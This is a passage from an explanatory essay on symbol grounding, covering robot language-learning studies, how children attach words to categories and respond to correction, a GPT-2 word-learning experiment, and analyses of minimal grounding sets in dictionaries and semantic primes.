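This is a large improvement, but it's not clear that the model got better at verbs. Every task involved putting one thing on or in another (a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, one block on another, an eggplant in a basket), so a model could do well without telling verbs apart. SALT made verbs only slightly easier to identify from the codes. On a scale of 0 to 100, a classifier scored 39.1 with SALT codes, 37.3 with the same kind of code without language, and 53.0 with the original movements. Li and colleagues acknowledge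 that they have not shown that the clearer codes caused the higher success.

The study also did not test learning by trial and error. The robot learned by imitating people who steered its arm and already knew how to fold and flip things. The study shows that movements contain some information about verbs that their results do not, but a learner might get that information from watching others.

### How often researchers isolate the role of language

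The findings on "xxx" and missing bottles come from researchers who set out to find failures. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, instead checked the evidence in 105 papers on robots and simulated agents that use language. They argue that success at a task does not show what language contributed, because better vision, more data or a better controller could also explain the success. Their example is the robot model CogACT, whose success rate changed substantially when its developers replaced the part that produces movements but kept the vision-language part the same.

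| Evidence in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Changing the language-based part of the system changed its behaviour | 97 (92.4%) |
| A matched comparison addressed the main alternative explanation | 85 (81.0%) |
| The researchers checked the language-based content against the agent's surroundings | 76 (72.4%) |
| An observed outcome led to a change in a later decision or attempt | 30 (28.6%) |

Most of these papers therefore show that language makes some difference. This is compatible with the failures on LIBERO, because a paper counted if it supported a single claim about what language does in the system. That claim could be about a planner that splits a task into steps, without showing that a robot has learned what "cup" refers to. Language can also change behaviour in the wrong way, as when a new instruction made π0.5 perform a different familiar task.

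The last row is closest to learning from mistakes and has by far the fewest papers. But Guo and colleagues chose papers to cover a range of methods, and they caution against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole field. One author did most of the classification.

### Who decides what counts as right

In all the systems that learned words from reward, someone who already knew the words decided what to reward. DeepMind's researchers specified which object counted as a pencil, and Liu and colleagues specified which object was correct to hold. An agent can learn an existing category from such rewards, as a person can from a guide's labels for mushrooms, but this doesn't explain how anyone first learned the category.

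Automated judgement still depends on people. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot model that describes each step of a task before carrying it out. A separate network, trained on movements that people had described, scores how well the description fits the movement, and the robot model learns to prefer descriptions with higher scores. The robot model's movements were about as good as those of a model that had learned directly from human descriptions.

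Agents can agree on names without a human teacher. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents invented words for images of imaginary creatures, rocks and artefacts. In each round, two agents saw the same image and each chose a word for it, and their only feedback was whether the words matched. Two agents needed an average of 16 rounds to reach 95 per cent agreement on three images, while 20 agents needed 4,572 rounds for ten images. However, the agents relied on a pretrained network to process the images, and calling a creature by the word for a rock had no consequence except that a partner might disagree.

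None of these systems learned from a consequence like the forager's stomach ache. Harnad and Cangelosi's simulated foragers came closer, because those that ate well left more offspring, but their world was far simpler than a robot's. A stronger test would let a robot drop and squeeze many objects and learn from the damage which ones to handle gently. If it then heard "brittle" a few times and applied the word correctly to objects it had never handled, it would have named a category it had learned from consequences alone.

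## How children attach names to categories

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, writes that once someone has learned a category directly, learning which word other people use for it "is trivial". On his view, the name is just one more response to things the learner can already tell apart. If he is right, a robot that had learned from breakages which objects to handle gently should pick up the word "brittle" almost at once.

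Harnad also thinks learning has to happen in this order. A correspondent, Andras Lorincz, had told him that his son's first word was "auto" and that the boy meant it. In *Re: Cangelosi/Harnad Symbols*, Harnad (2000) answered that cars, mothers and fathers are trivial categories, unlike the sexes of newborn chicks. He argued that hearing a name alongside the right thing is not enough for hard categories, because a learner who can't yet tell the kinds apart doesn't know what the name belongs to.

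Children hear names for categories they have not finished forming. Hearing a name might help a child form the category, but the child might also attach the name to a wider category than adults do.

### Names that come before the category

In 2007, Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked adults to imagine exploring another planet, where they had to approach one kind of alien and move away from another. One kind had a flatter base and a slight ridge on its head, and the other had a rounder base and a smoother head. A bell or a buzz signalled whether each choice was right. Some people then also saw a made-up name for the alien, "leebish" or "grecious". They learned faster, although the name gave them no information beyond the bell or buzz. In a second experiment, with 75 people, spoken names also helped, but watching the alien move to where it "lived" on the planet did not, although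 this was just as informative.

The effect may be fragile. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults, and those given names did not learn faster. Compared with people given no names, people who heard the names were 4.6 percentage points more accurate on average over all 144 trials, and people who read them were 3.9 points less accurate. Either difference could be due to chance. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, call the result a failure to replicate.

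The new participants were aged up to 78, used their own computers and did worse overall than the original students, so the two experiments are not perfectly comparable. The analysis in the 2025 report also treated each person's nine scores as if they came from nine different people. That makes differences between groups look more certain than they are and can hide differences in how fast people improved. The replication is a good reason to doubt the original result but does not refute it.

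Names might also make some categories easier to learn and others harder. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computer model in which a name creates expectations about how the category is organised. Learning speeds up if the expectations fit the category and slows down if they don't. For example, a child who expected names to go with shapes would learn "ball" faster and "wooden" more slowly.

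In 2010, Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Sandra Waxman found that three- and four-month-old infants formed a category from pictures of dinosaurs or fish if they heard a naming phrase with each picture, but not if they heard tones. Infants that young are unlikely to have learned the name, so speech may have helped by making them look for what the pictures had in common.

Older children can use words they already know to help them learn new categories. In *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023), 97 children aged four to six learned new categories better when the features were colours with familiar names, such as red. A child who can say "the red ones" has a rule to test. This can't explain how children learn their first words, because it requires them to know some already.

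### "Dog" for a cow

Young children often use a word for more things than adults do, which psychologists call overextension. The standard example is a child who says "dog" for cows, horses and other four-legged animals. Rescorla (1980), in *Overextension in Early Language Development*, followed six children from their first birthdays until they could say about 75 words, at around 18 months. Their mothers kept diaries of each new word and what the child called by it.

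The children in Rescorla's study overextended a third of their 445 words. One odd use was enough for a word to count, so a third is probably a high estimate. Twelve common words, including "dog", accounted for 37 per cent of the overextended words. The children overextended all of their words for letters and 76 per cent of their words for vehicles, but only 28 per cent of their words for animals.

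Rescorla sorted the children's 190 unusual uses of words into types. In 105, the child extended a word to something in the same broad category, such as "truck" for a bus or "horse" for a goat. In 36, the child seemed to be pointing out a likeness, as when one called a centipede "comb". In another 47, the child seemed to be commenting on something absent. One said "doll" about the place in the crib where the doll usually lay, probably referring to the missing doll rather than calling the crib a doll.

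A child who calls a cow "dog" may still know that cows and dogs are different animals. Rescorla cites earlier researchers who found that children sometimes understand a word correctly while overextending it in speech. One child in her own study picked out an apple when asked for one, then threw it across the room and said "ball". If a child can already tell cows from dogs but has no word for cows, Harnad's claim fits well, because the child only has to learn the word "cow". If the child has a single category for all four-legged animals, the child must also learn to tell cows from the rest.

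The diaries also suggest what children base their use of a word on. Rescorla could identify a single basis for 390 uses, correct and incorrect. In 229 it was how something looked, sounded, felt or smelled, and in 87 it was an action. One child said "heavy" while trying to lift a bucket. Only 13 uses depended on an object's function alone. This doesn't show that function matters little to children, because Rescorla had set aside uses in which appearance and function went together, as when a child says "shoe" for a shoe on someone's foot.

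### Mistakes about things and mistakes about words

Children can learn from feedback from the world which things to eat or stroke, but only other speakers can show them which things a word covers. A child who bites into a wax apple finds out that it isn't food, but the taste doesn't show that "apple" is the wrong word, and many adults would call it an apple. Similarly, a cow behaves the same way whether a child calls it "cow" or "dog".

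In *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?*, Harnad contrasts the feedback from eating a poisonous mushroom with the gentler correction of an instructor, who may be passing on what somebody else learned from bad experience. An instructor can be wrong about a mushroom, and a stomach ache would prove it, but the standard for names is how other speakers use them.

People can correct a child's use of a word without meaning to teach. A child who wants the toy cow but asks for the "dog" may be handed the wrong toy. Researchers call this communicative feedback because it shows only that the message failed. Corrective feedback, in the narrower sense used in language studies, supplies a better form.

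Parents may correct a child who uses the wrong name for something, even if they ignore the child's grammatical mistakes. Many psychologists doubt that parents correct children much, but that debate is mainly about grammar. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval depended on whether a statement was true rather than grammatical. One mother accepted "He a girl" because it was true. Another corrected her daughter's grammatical sentence "There's the animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse.

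Adults often correct children indirectly, by rephrasing what they said. If a child points at a cow and says "dog", a parent might ask "You can see a cow?" or say "Yes, the cow's eating". Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, looked for such reformulations in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated mistaken utterances more often than they repeated correct ones, and did so most with the younger children, who made more mistakes. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, grammar and word choice at similar rates.

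The children noticed at least some of these reformulations. They sometimes repeated the new form or acknowledged it in their next turn, and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them. But repeating "cow" once is weak evidence of learning. To have learned the word, the child also has to use "cow" for other cows and stop calling them dogs.

*Role of adult input in young children's category evolution. I* (Mervis and Mervis, 1988) lists three things adults do that might narrow a child's overextended word. They may use the right name without being prompted, correct the child, or demonstrate a feature that matters, for example by showing the child how a farmer milks a cow.

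In *Inappropriate Word Usage in Young Children*, Chapman visited four children at home for ten months, starting when they were nine or ten months old, and followed their use of the words "ball", "car", "dog", "hat" and "kitty". When a child used one of these words for something similar but wrong, she accepted it, corrected it and gave the right name, or corrected it and added an explanation. Correction with an explanation seemed to work best, and acceptance worst. With so few children the result is only suggestive, but it makes sense if their categories were too broad, because a child learns from "That's a cow" that this animal is an exception, while an explanation can point out a feature that also identifies other cows.

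Feedback does not always improve word learning. In *Child-Robot Interactions for Second Language Tutoring to Preschool Children*, Vogt, de Haas and colleagues (2017) had a robot teach 85 Dutch-speaking three-year-olds to count to four in English. Some children heard praise and reformulations, some heard only explicit corrections, and some got no feedback. The three groups did not differ reliably in how much they learned. Vogt and colleagues think the lesson probably repeated the words too few times for any difference to appear.

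### Remembering a name and remembering what it means

Krishnan, Sellars and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of evaluative right/wrong feedback on phonological and semantic processes*, tested how feedback affects learning the sound of a new word and, separately, part of its meaning. Eighty adults saw pictures of 24 unfamiliar underwater plants and animals and heard a sentence about each, such as "Tavepu has a striped body". Half the adults practised recalling the names and the other half practised recalling the facts. The screen showed whether an answer was right or wrong for 12 of the items, and showed only that the person had answered for the rest. Everyone kept hearing the correct sentences between attempts.

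A week later, people who had practised the names remembered an average of 4.0 of the 12 that had come with feedback and 3.3 of the 12 that had not. Feedback made no reliable difference to people who had practised the facts. However, this difference between the groups comes from an analysis that Krishnan and colleagues had not planned. They had predicted that the effect of feedback would depend on both what people practised and what they were tested on, and the results did not confirm this.

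The scoring may also have made feedback less useful for the facts. People had to repeat them word for word, so someone who said "has orange leaves" instead of "has orange tendrils" saw that the answer was wrong, perhaps without understanding why. "Meaning" here was a fact about one picture. Nobody had to work out which other plants or animals the name covered, so the experiment can't show whether correction helps a child stop calling cows dogs.

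The pictures were easy to tell apart, so people had no difficult category to learn first. Yet after six rounds of hearing and repeating the names and five of trying to recall them, they remembered only 30 per cent of the names a week later. This limits how easy naming can be. Harnad's claim is still consistent with the result if "trivial" means that nothing remains to be discovered about the category, though learning the sound of the word may still take a lot of practice.

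### Names without correction

Children can begin to learn a word after hearing it once or twice, an ability called fast mapping. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett demonstrated this in a classic 1978 study. A teacher casually asked preschool children to bring the "chromium" tray, which was olive green, and not the one in a more familiar colour. The children could work out which tray the teacher wanted, and some still remembered something about the word a week or more later.

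Young children find it easier to pick the right object for a new word than to remember the word later. In 2008, Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and an unfamiliar one, then asked for one of them by an unfamiliar name. The children usually chose the unfamiliar object, but five minutes later they could not reliably pick it out by that name. They did better when the experimenter had also held up the object and named it. Fast mapping of this kind depends on words the child already knows, since a child who didn't know the words "cup" and "car" could not rule out a cup and a car.

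In cross-situational learning, a learner who can't tell from one occasion what a word refers to works it out from several. Suppose a child hears "bosa" and "manu" while looking at a ring and a star, then hears "bosa" and "colat" while looking at the ring and a cross. "Bosa" has now occurred twice with the ring and once with each of the other shapes, so the ring is the best guess.

In 2008, Linda Smith and Chen Yu tested whether infants of 12 and 14 months could match words to objects when no single example showed which went with which. The infants saw 30 slides, each with two objects and two spoken words. There were six words and six objects in total. Each word came up ten times, always with its own object present, while any other object was there about twice on average. After less than four minutes, the infants tended to look longer at the right object when they heard its name. They had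 received no correction and had not needed to act on anything.

It is less clear that learners really count. In 2013, John Trueswell and colleagues proposed that learners make a single guess about a word's meaning, keep it if it fits the next time they hear the word, and drop it if it doesn't. Adults in their experiments who had guessed wrongly the last time they heard a word did no better than chance the next time, as if they had forgotten the alternatives. Daniel Yurovsky and Michael Frank later found signs that people also remember something about the alternatives, particularly when there are few. If learners do guess and check, this is a form of trial and error in which they find out from a later scene, rather than from a teacher, that a guess was wrong.

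Hearing only correct uses could also narrow "dog". This is surprising, because a child who thinks "dog" means any four-legged animal will agree with an adult every time the adult calls a dog "dog". Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007) pointed out that the examples are still informative. Suppose the child knows 40 four-legged animals, ten of which are dogs, and adults choose examples at random from the things a word covers. Then:

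evidence for the narrow meaning over the wide one = (40 / 10)ⁿ

Here n is the number of examples. One example of a dog favours the narrow meaning by 4 to 1, and three favour it by 64 to 1, because if "dog" also covered many other animals, the examples would probably have included one of them. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, preschool children and adults who heard a new name for three Dalmatians restricted it to Dalmatians more than those who heard it for only one. The strength of this evidence depends on how adults choose their examples. Hearing the word used for the family's own dog three times does not give the child three independent examples.

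### One child's recordings

All these experiments simplified what children see and hear. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between six months and about two years of age. They paired about 600,000 video frames with 37,500 things people said nearby, mostly to him. The 61 hours of video covered only about 1 per cent of the time he was awake.

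One part of their neural network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance had occurred together and less similar if they had not. Leaving out a scaling factor, the network tried to increase this number for each frame:

match = e^(similarity to its own utterance) / sum of e^(similarity) over all the utterances in the batch

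If the similarity is 2 for the right utterance and 0 for each of three others, the match is 7.4 / 10.4, or 0.71. The network therefore had errors to learn from, but these were based on what had occurred together, and no adult judged its use of a word.

In the main test, the network received one of 22 words and chose among four frames from the same child's recordings. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In a test of 64 words with pictures of new objects on plain backgrounds, it was right only 34.7 per cent of the time. The network had learned to connect many words with things this child saw, but it had learned the categories much less well than a child would need to.

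Vong and Brenden Lake (2025) have since trained networks on more than 500 hours of automatically transcribed recordings from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned some words, so the first result did not depend on one unusual child. Alvin Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how well the speech in recordings from children's homes matched what was in view. Speakers named clearly visible things fairly rarely, and such matches were much rarer than in the captioned pictures that developers normally use.

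These networks are good evidence that a learner can connect some words with things through exposure alone, but weaker evidence about whether children need to act. The child with the camera chose where to look, picked things up and turned them over, and adults often talked about whatever he was doing. The network did none of this, but the child's actions shaped the video it learned from. Most of the words in the tests also named things that look different from one another. Harnad's argument for correction concerns categories whose features are hard to find, and neither these networks nor Smith and Yu's infants had to learn such a category.

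### Trying out words in text

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, tested whether trying out words and getting feedback speeds up learning in a language model. Their "student" was GPT-2, a small model by current standards, with random initial connections. In three of every four training steps, it learned in the usual way by predicting the next word in ordinary text. In the fourth, it received the first few words of a sentence and wrote the rest. A "teacher", an identical model already trained for 100,000 steps, completed the same sentence.

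A third model scored both versions by estimating how much training a model normally needs to write like that. The reward was:

reward = log(usual training step for such a text / student's current step)

The student got a positive reward if it wrote at step 500 as models usually write at step 5,000, and a negative one if it still wrote that way at step 50,000. It learned from both its own scored attempt and the teacher's. Ma and colleagues call this corrective feedback, although the teacher wrote another sentence instead of correcting the student's.

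They counted a word as learned when the student's difficulty in predicting it had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. The table gives the averages for common words when the training text included speech to children.

| What the student learned from | Time to learn a word (log₁₀ of training steps) | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 2.94 | 870 |
| Text and its own attempts | 2.90 | 790 |
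| Text and the teacher's versions | 2.60 | 400 |
| Text, its own attempts and the teacher's versions | 2.10 | 130 |

Attempts helped little without the teacher's versions for comparison, but the two together cut the time to about a seventh. However, students that learned from text alone had picked up about as many words by the end of training. The teacher had also received ten times as much training as the students ever got, and the scoring model was larger still, so part of the early gain may have come from what the teacher and scoring model had already learned.

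When the teacher avoided 40 words, the student learned those words more slowly. The student's own practice seemed to matter most for grammatical words and words such as verbs, and less for nouns. Ma and colleagues suggest that learning what concrete nouns mean requires contact with the world outside language. They also warn against applying their results to children.

The experiment used only text. "Learning a word" meant getting better at predicting where it occurs, and the reward depended on how mature the writing looked, not on whether it accurately described anything. A student could do well by learning that "dog" often comes before "barked". It never saw an animal, so it could not mistakenly call a cow a dog as a child might, and the teacher had no such mistake to correct.

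## How many words a dictionary needs grounded

Researchers can calculate the smallest number of words a reader must already know to learn all the other words in a dictionary by looking them up. Nobody knows how many words a child must learn before being able to learn the rest from definitions.

### Following the definitions

The calculation treats a dictionary as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every word in a definition to the word it defines. Here is a dictionary of six words.

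| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| good | bad |
| bad | good |
| food | eat, good |
| eat | food |
| apple | food, good |
| poison | bad, food |

Suppose a reader already knows a set U of these words. A word is definable from U if every word in its definition is either in U or definable from U. U is a grounding set if every word outside U is definable from it.

Blondin Massé and colleagues work out in rounds which words a reader can learn. In each round, the reader learns every word whose definition contains only known words, and the process stops when a round adds no words. A reader who starts with "bad" and "eat" learns "good" in the first round, "food" in the second, and "apple" and "poison" in the third. A reader who starts with "good" and "bad" learns nothing, because "food" and "eat" depend on each other and the other two words need "food".

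The second reader is stuck because "food" and "eat" form a circle and the reader knows neither. A grounding set must contain at least one word from every circle. A reader who knows no word in a circle can't learn any of them first, because each word's definition contains another word in the circle that the reader would have to learn earlier.

Knowing at least one word in every circle is also enough to learn the rest of the dictionary. A reader can start from any unknown word, move to an unknown word in its definition, and keep going. This path can't return to a word it has already passed, because that would form a circle with no known words. The dictionary is finite, so the path must end at an unknown word whose definition contains only known words. The reader can learn that word, then repeat the search until no unknown words are left. A grounding set is therefore what mathematicians call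 a feedback vertex set, a set of points that includes at least one from every circle.

### Kernel, core and satellites

No definition in the small dictionary uses "apple" or "poison", so neither can be part of a circle and nobody needs to know them in advance. In a real dictionary, removing such words leaves others that no remaining definition uses, so researchers keep removing words until every word left helps to define another. The remaining words are called the kernel. In the small dictionary, the kernel is "good", "bad", "food" and "eat".

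A kernel is always a grounding set, but usually not the smallest. The kernel divides into groups in which the arrows lead from any word to any other. In this example, "good" and "bad" form one group, and "food" and "eat" form another. An arrow runs from "good" to "food", but none runs from the second group to the first. The core is the part of the kernel whose words are defined using only words in that part, so the core is "good" and "bad". The rest of the kernel, "food" and "eat", is a satellite.

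A minimal grounding set needs one word from each of these two circles: either "good" or "bad", and either "food" or "eat". The graph gives no reason to prefer any one of the four possible sets.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Checking whether a particular set of words grounds a dictionary is quick, but finding the smallest such set is NP-hard. This means that a fast method that worked on every graph would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The problem is hard because circles overlap, so the best word to choose for one circle depends on the words chosen for others. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since even a kernel of 40 words has about a trillion subsets.

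Dictionaries are easier to solve than the worst case. Each group can be solved separately, because no circle passes through two of them, and simple rules eliminate many words. In the small dictionary, the only word in the definition of "eat" is "food", so any circle through "eat" also passes through "food", and the reader can ground "food" instead. Removing "eat" and joining its incoming arrows to its outgoing ones leaves an arrow from "food" to itself, and a word that defines itself has to be in the grounding set. Doing the same with "bad" adds "good" to the set, and "food" and "good" together are one of the four minimal sets. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding*, used rules like these to shrink a graph of Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary from 97,495 words to 1,968, which took minutes at most on a desktop computer.

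The rest of the work is a search. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues, in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, gave each word a number x, which is 1 if the word is in the grounding set and 0 if it is not. The problem is then:

minimise the sum of x over all words, where the sum of x over each circle is at least 1

A real dictionary has far too many circles to list. The program can start with a few of them, find the smallest set of words that breaks those, and look for a circle that the set doesn't break. It adds that circle to the list and tries again. Once the set breaks every circle, it is a minimal grounding set.

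### Four English dictionaries

Two of the dictionaries that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues analysed, published by Cambridge and Longman, are for people learning English. Their publishers set out to write every definition with about 2,000 common words, but Blondin Massé and colleagues found many words in the definitions that were not on the publishers' lists. The researchers therefore could not use the lists as grounding sets and had to work out their own. By contrast, Learn These Words First (2016), the website of another learner's dictionary, says that anyone who understands Longman's 2,000 words can read Longman's other 78,000 definitions without meeting a circular definition.

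They also analysed a larger Merriam-Webster dictionary and WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. The table counts only the first meaning of each word.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Core | Satellites | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 2,009 | 232 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 1,786 | 540 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 6,392 | 3,410 | 1,094 |
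| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 7,977 | 2,978 | 1,396 |

Someone who knew the right 373 words could, in principle, learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary by looking them up. The figures for WordNet and Merriam-Webster, which took several days to compute, are only close to the minimum, so slightly smaller sets may exist. In all four dictionaries, the minimal set is about 1.5 per cent of the words or a little less. Each dictionary has an enormous number of minimal sets.

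Every minimal set that the researchers found contained both core and satellite words, with satellite words overrepresented. They make up 10 per cent of Cambridge's kernel but 16 per cent of its minimal set, and 35 per cent of WordNet's kernel but 49 per cent of its minimal set. This may be because, as in the small dictionary, a reader must know a word in each satellite circle, however many core words they know, while one well-placed word in a large core can break many circles at once.

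People produce the same structure when they write definitions themselves. In an online game the group designed, players define a word, then every word they used to define it, and so on until every word is defined. The resulting dictionaries averaged 182 words. About 93 per cent of these were in the kernel, and a minimal grounding set contained 33 words, or 18 per cent. The figure of 1.5 per cent therefore applies to large dictionaries, which contain thousands of words that no definition uses.

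### Words nobody can point to

If people learn grounding words first, those words should be common and learned young. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues checked this against databases of how often people use words, when adults think they learned them and how concrete people judge them to be. In all four dictionaries, the core words were the most frequent and the earliest learned, followed by the satellites and then the words outside the kernel.

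This supports the theory only weakly. The differences were modest, and the age differences shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for word frequency. Common words are convenient for writing definitions, and children hear them more often, so they could end up in the core and be learned early even if grounding played no role.

Satellite words were the most concrete, and core words were about as abstract as the words outside the kernel. This fits poorly with the theory. If people learn the grounding words through their senses and actions, we would expect those words to be the most concrete, as Blondin Massé and colleagues suggested in 2008. Satellite words further from the core were even more concrete, but also rarer and learned later, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call "a puzzle".

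Core words made up between 51 and 84 per cent of the minimal sets. A reader starting with one of these sets would therefore have to learn many words that don't name things to point at or pick up. Choosing a different minimal set does not always avoid this, because if all the words in a circle are abstract, the reader has to learn one of them without a definition. In the six-word dictionary, a reader can choose "food" over "eat", but every grounding set has to include "good" or "bad".

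Harnad's group can reply that people may still be able to learn an abstract word from experience. A teacher can say "that's good" of some things and "that's not good" of others, and a forager who gets a stomach ache from a toadstool learns something about "bad" as well as about toadstools. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that people can learn "glee" from examples of someone who looks gleeful, acts gleefully and has reason to be glad. They also point out that "concrete" has more than one sense. It can describe an object, even one that nobody can perceive, such as a quark, or something that anyone can see, even if it is only a property, such as a shape.

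This answer works well for "good" and "glee", but less well for "another" and "misfortune", which the same researchers think people are more likely to learn through definitions. Nobody has checked, word by word, whether a person could learn a whole minimal set by trial and error. A more direct test of the theory would be to look for the smallest grounding set containing only words people can learn this way. That set would probably be larger than the minimal sets in the table, and for some dictionaries it might not exist.

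The concreteness result has changed between analyses. Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2009), in *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space*, describe the core as less concrete than the words around it in one place and more concrete in another. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* reported that the core was more concrete than the satellites, but the group later found the opposite. The later result is probably more reliable, because *Hidden Structure* had concreteness ratings for only about a quarter of the words. However, the later paper contradicts itself on whether the core words in minimal sets are more or less concrete than other core words.

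Goulet and colleagues looked again in 2025, using eight dictionaries. They found no clear trend in ordinary dictionary graphs. In graphs of meanings, built to address some of the problems described below, the words left after each stage of reduction were more abstract, though people learned them younger. They also list 61 words that remained in all eight ordinary dictionaries after reduction. These words belong to the hardest part of the calculation and are not a grounding set, but they give an idea of the mixture. They include "finger", "water", "soft" and "taste", as well as "law", "attention", "mind" and "power".

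### What the graph leaves out

Researchers have to simplify the definitions before drawing the arrows. They usually keep only the first meaning of each word, because a computer can't easily tell which meaning is used in a definition. Longman defines "dominant" as the fifth note of a musical scale, but it lists 16 meanings of "scale", and the musical one is not the most common. An arrow from the wrong meaning of "scale" can create a false circle or hide a real one.

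The graphs also ignore word order and grammar. For example, the German word "Schadenfreude" means "glee at another's misfortune". A graph records only that this definition contains "glee", "another" and "misfortune", so "another's glee at misfortune" would look the same in the graph.

The counts for full-sized dictionaries leave out words such as "if" and "not", on the grounds that they don't name categories. But a reader who doesn't understand "not" can't learn "bad" from "not good". Blondin Massé and colleagues did count such words in the fifteen-word dictionary that defines an apple as a "red fruit". Its smallest grounding set was "bad", "light", "thing", "not" and "or", and the full-sized counts leave out the last two.

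In other ways the graph is too strict. It requires a reader to know every word in a definition, although people can often understand a definition without knowing every word. Blondin Massé and colleagues suggest requiring only a certain percentage of the words. If half were enough, a reader of the six-word dictionary could start with only "good", then learn "bad", then "food" from half of its definition, and then the rest. The minimum would fall from two words to one, but the reader would know only that food had something to do with being good.

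Goulet and colleagues tried to deal with meanings and grammar by translating definitions into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a graph of concepts. Many of the concepts have numbered senses, so "admonish" has one number when it means to warn and another when it means to scold. The notation also represents "not" as part of the structure of a sentence. They then drew an arrow from each concept in a definition to the concept it defined.

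The translation lost many definitions, leaving only 59,411 of Merriam-Webster's 301,240 in the final graph. Different definitions often ended up with the same label, and the researchers kept only the first, which partly brought back the simplification they wanted to avoid. Many concepts also appeared in definitions but had no definition of their own. Seven of the eight kernels were larger than in the ordinary graphs, even though they came from fewer definitions. Goulet and colleagues have not yet calculated minimal grounding sets for these graphs, so it isn't clear whether more words would need grounding too.

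How much the preparation matters is easiest to see from a single dictionary. Five graphs of Longman have given these results.

| Analysis | Words or concepts | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picard and colleagues | 23,998 | 2,001 | Not calculated |
| *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* | 70,545 | 4,656 | 2,254 |
| *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
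| Goulet and colleagues, ordinary graph | 35,599 | 1,988 | Not calculated |
| Goulet and colleagues, meaning graph | 21,869 | 3,450 | Not calculated |

The two estimates of the minimal set differ by a factor of five. One graph had more than twice as many words as the other, which must explain part of the gap. It's safer to conclude that a reader of Longman needs between a few hundred and a few thousand words than to rely on the figure of 452.

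Even a perfect count would not show how people learn the words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues consider it "almost certainly false" that people learn one minimal set from experience and everything else from definitions. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* adds that people may need more than a minimal set, or may get by with less and put up with gaps. The count supports Harnad's claim that a small base could be enough, but neither the count nor the regress of definitions shows whether people learn that base by trial and error.

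### A universal list of basic meanings

All these counts use the dictionary's definitions as written. Some linguists have instead looked for a fixed list of basic meanings and rewritten definitions to use only those. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz believed that such a list existed and called it "the alphabet of human thoughts". In *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, Wierzbicka (2021) recounts her search for it. She proposed 14 meanings in 1972, and the list grew as she and other linguists tested it on more languages. In 2014, she and Cliff Goddard announced that it was complete, with 65 meanings.

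They call these meanings semantic primes, and they call the system built on them the Natural Semantic Metalanguage. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) includes "someone", "body", "know", "want", "see", "touch", "good", "bad", "big", "not", "if", "because" and "maybe". According to the theory, any word in any language can be paraphrased with the primes (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*). Linguists have applied the approach to more than 30 languages, according to Griffith University's *Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM)*. Boas (2025) lists translation, cultural analysis and language teaching among the uses of such systems.

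A prime is supposed to be a meaning that nothing simpler can explain and that every language can express. A word in a minimal grounding set only has to help break the circular definitions in one dictionary, and another word might do just as well. This is why the six-word dictionary needs only one of "good" and "bad" in its minimal set, while Wierzbicka's list has both.

To test whether the primes could support a real dictionary, David Bullock rewrote the definitions of Longman's 2,000 defining words, then asked students to identify the words from the new definitions (*NSM + LDOCE*, 2011). *NSM-LDOCE Non-Circular Dictionary* (Learn These Words First, 2016) explains how he removed circular definitions. A computer program found the circles, and rewording one definition was usually enough to break each one. Three circles remained until he treated "colour", "number" and "shape" as extra primes,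 though he later found definitions for these too. The first version also needed about 700 intermediate words, which he defined with the primes and then used in other definitions. He had cut these to 300 by 2014 (*Learn these words first*).

The resulting dictionary is built in layers, from the primes to 300 intermediate words, then to 2,000 defining words, and then to most of Longman. Its base is far smaller than the 452 words that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues needed for the same dictionary. The two results are compatible, because 452 is the minimum for Longman's own definitions, and rewriting definitions changes which words are defined in circles. Both numbers therefore depend on how the definitions are written and are not fixed by English itself. A writer can usually reduce the number of words that need grounding by writing longer definitions.

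Critics doubt that such a short list is enough. *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a thesis on how computers interpret compound nouns, argues that the number of basic elements must be "of the order of thousands at least". It cites early language programs such as one by Yorick Wilks, which used 70 elements and, the thesis argues, fell far short of the richness of ordinary meaning. Bullock's dictionary partly answers this objection by showing that a writer can define a large vocabulary from a short list, but it does not show how much of each word's meaning the definition preserves.

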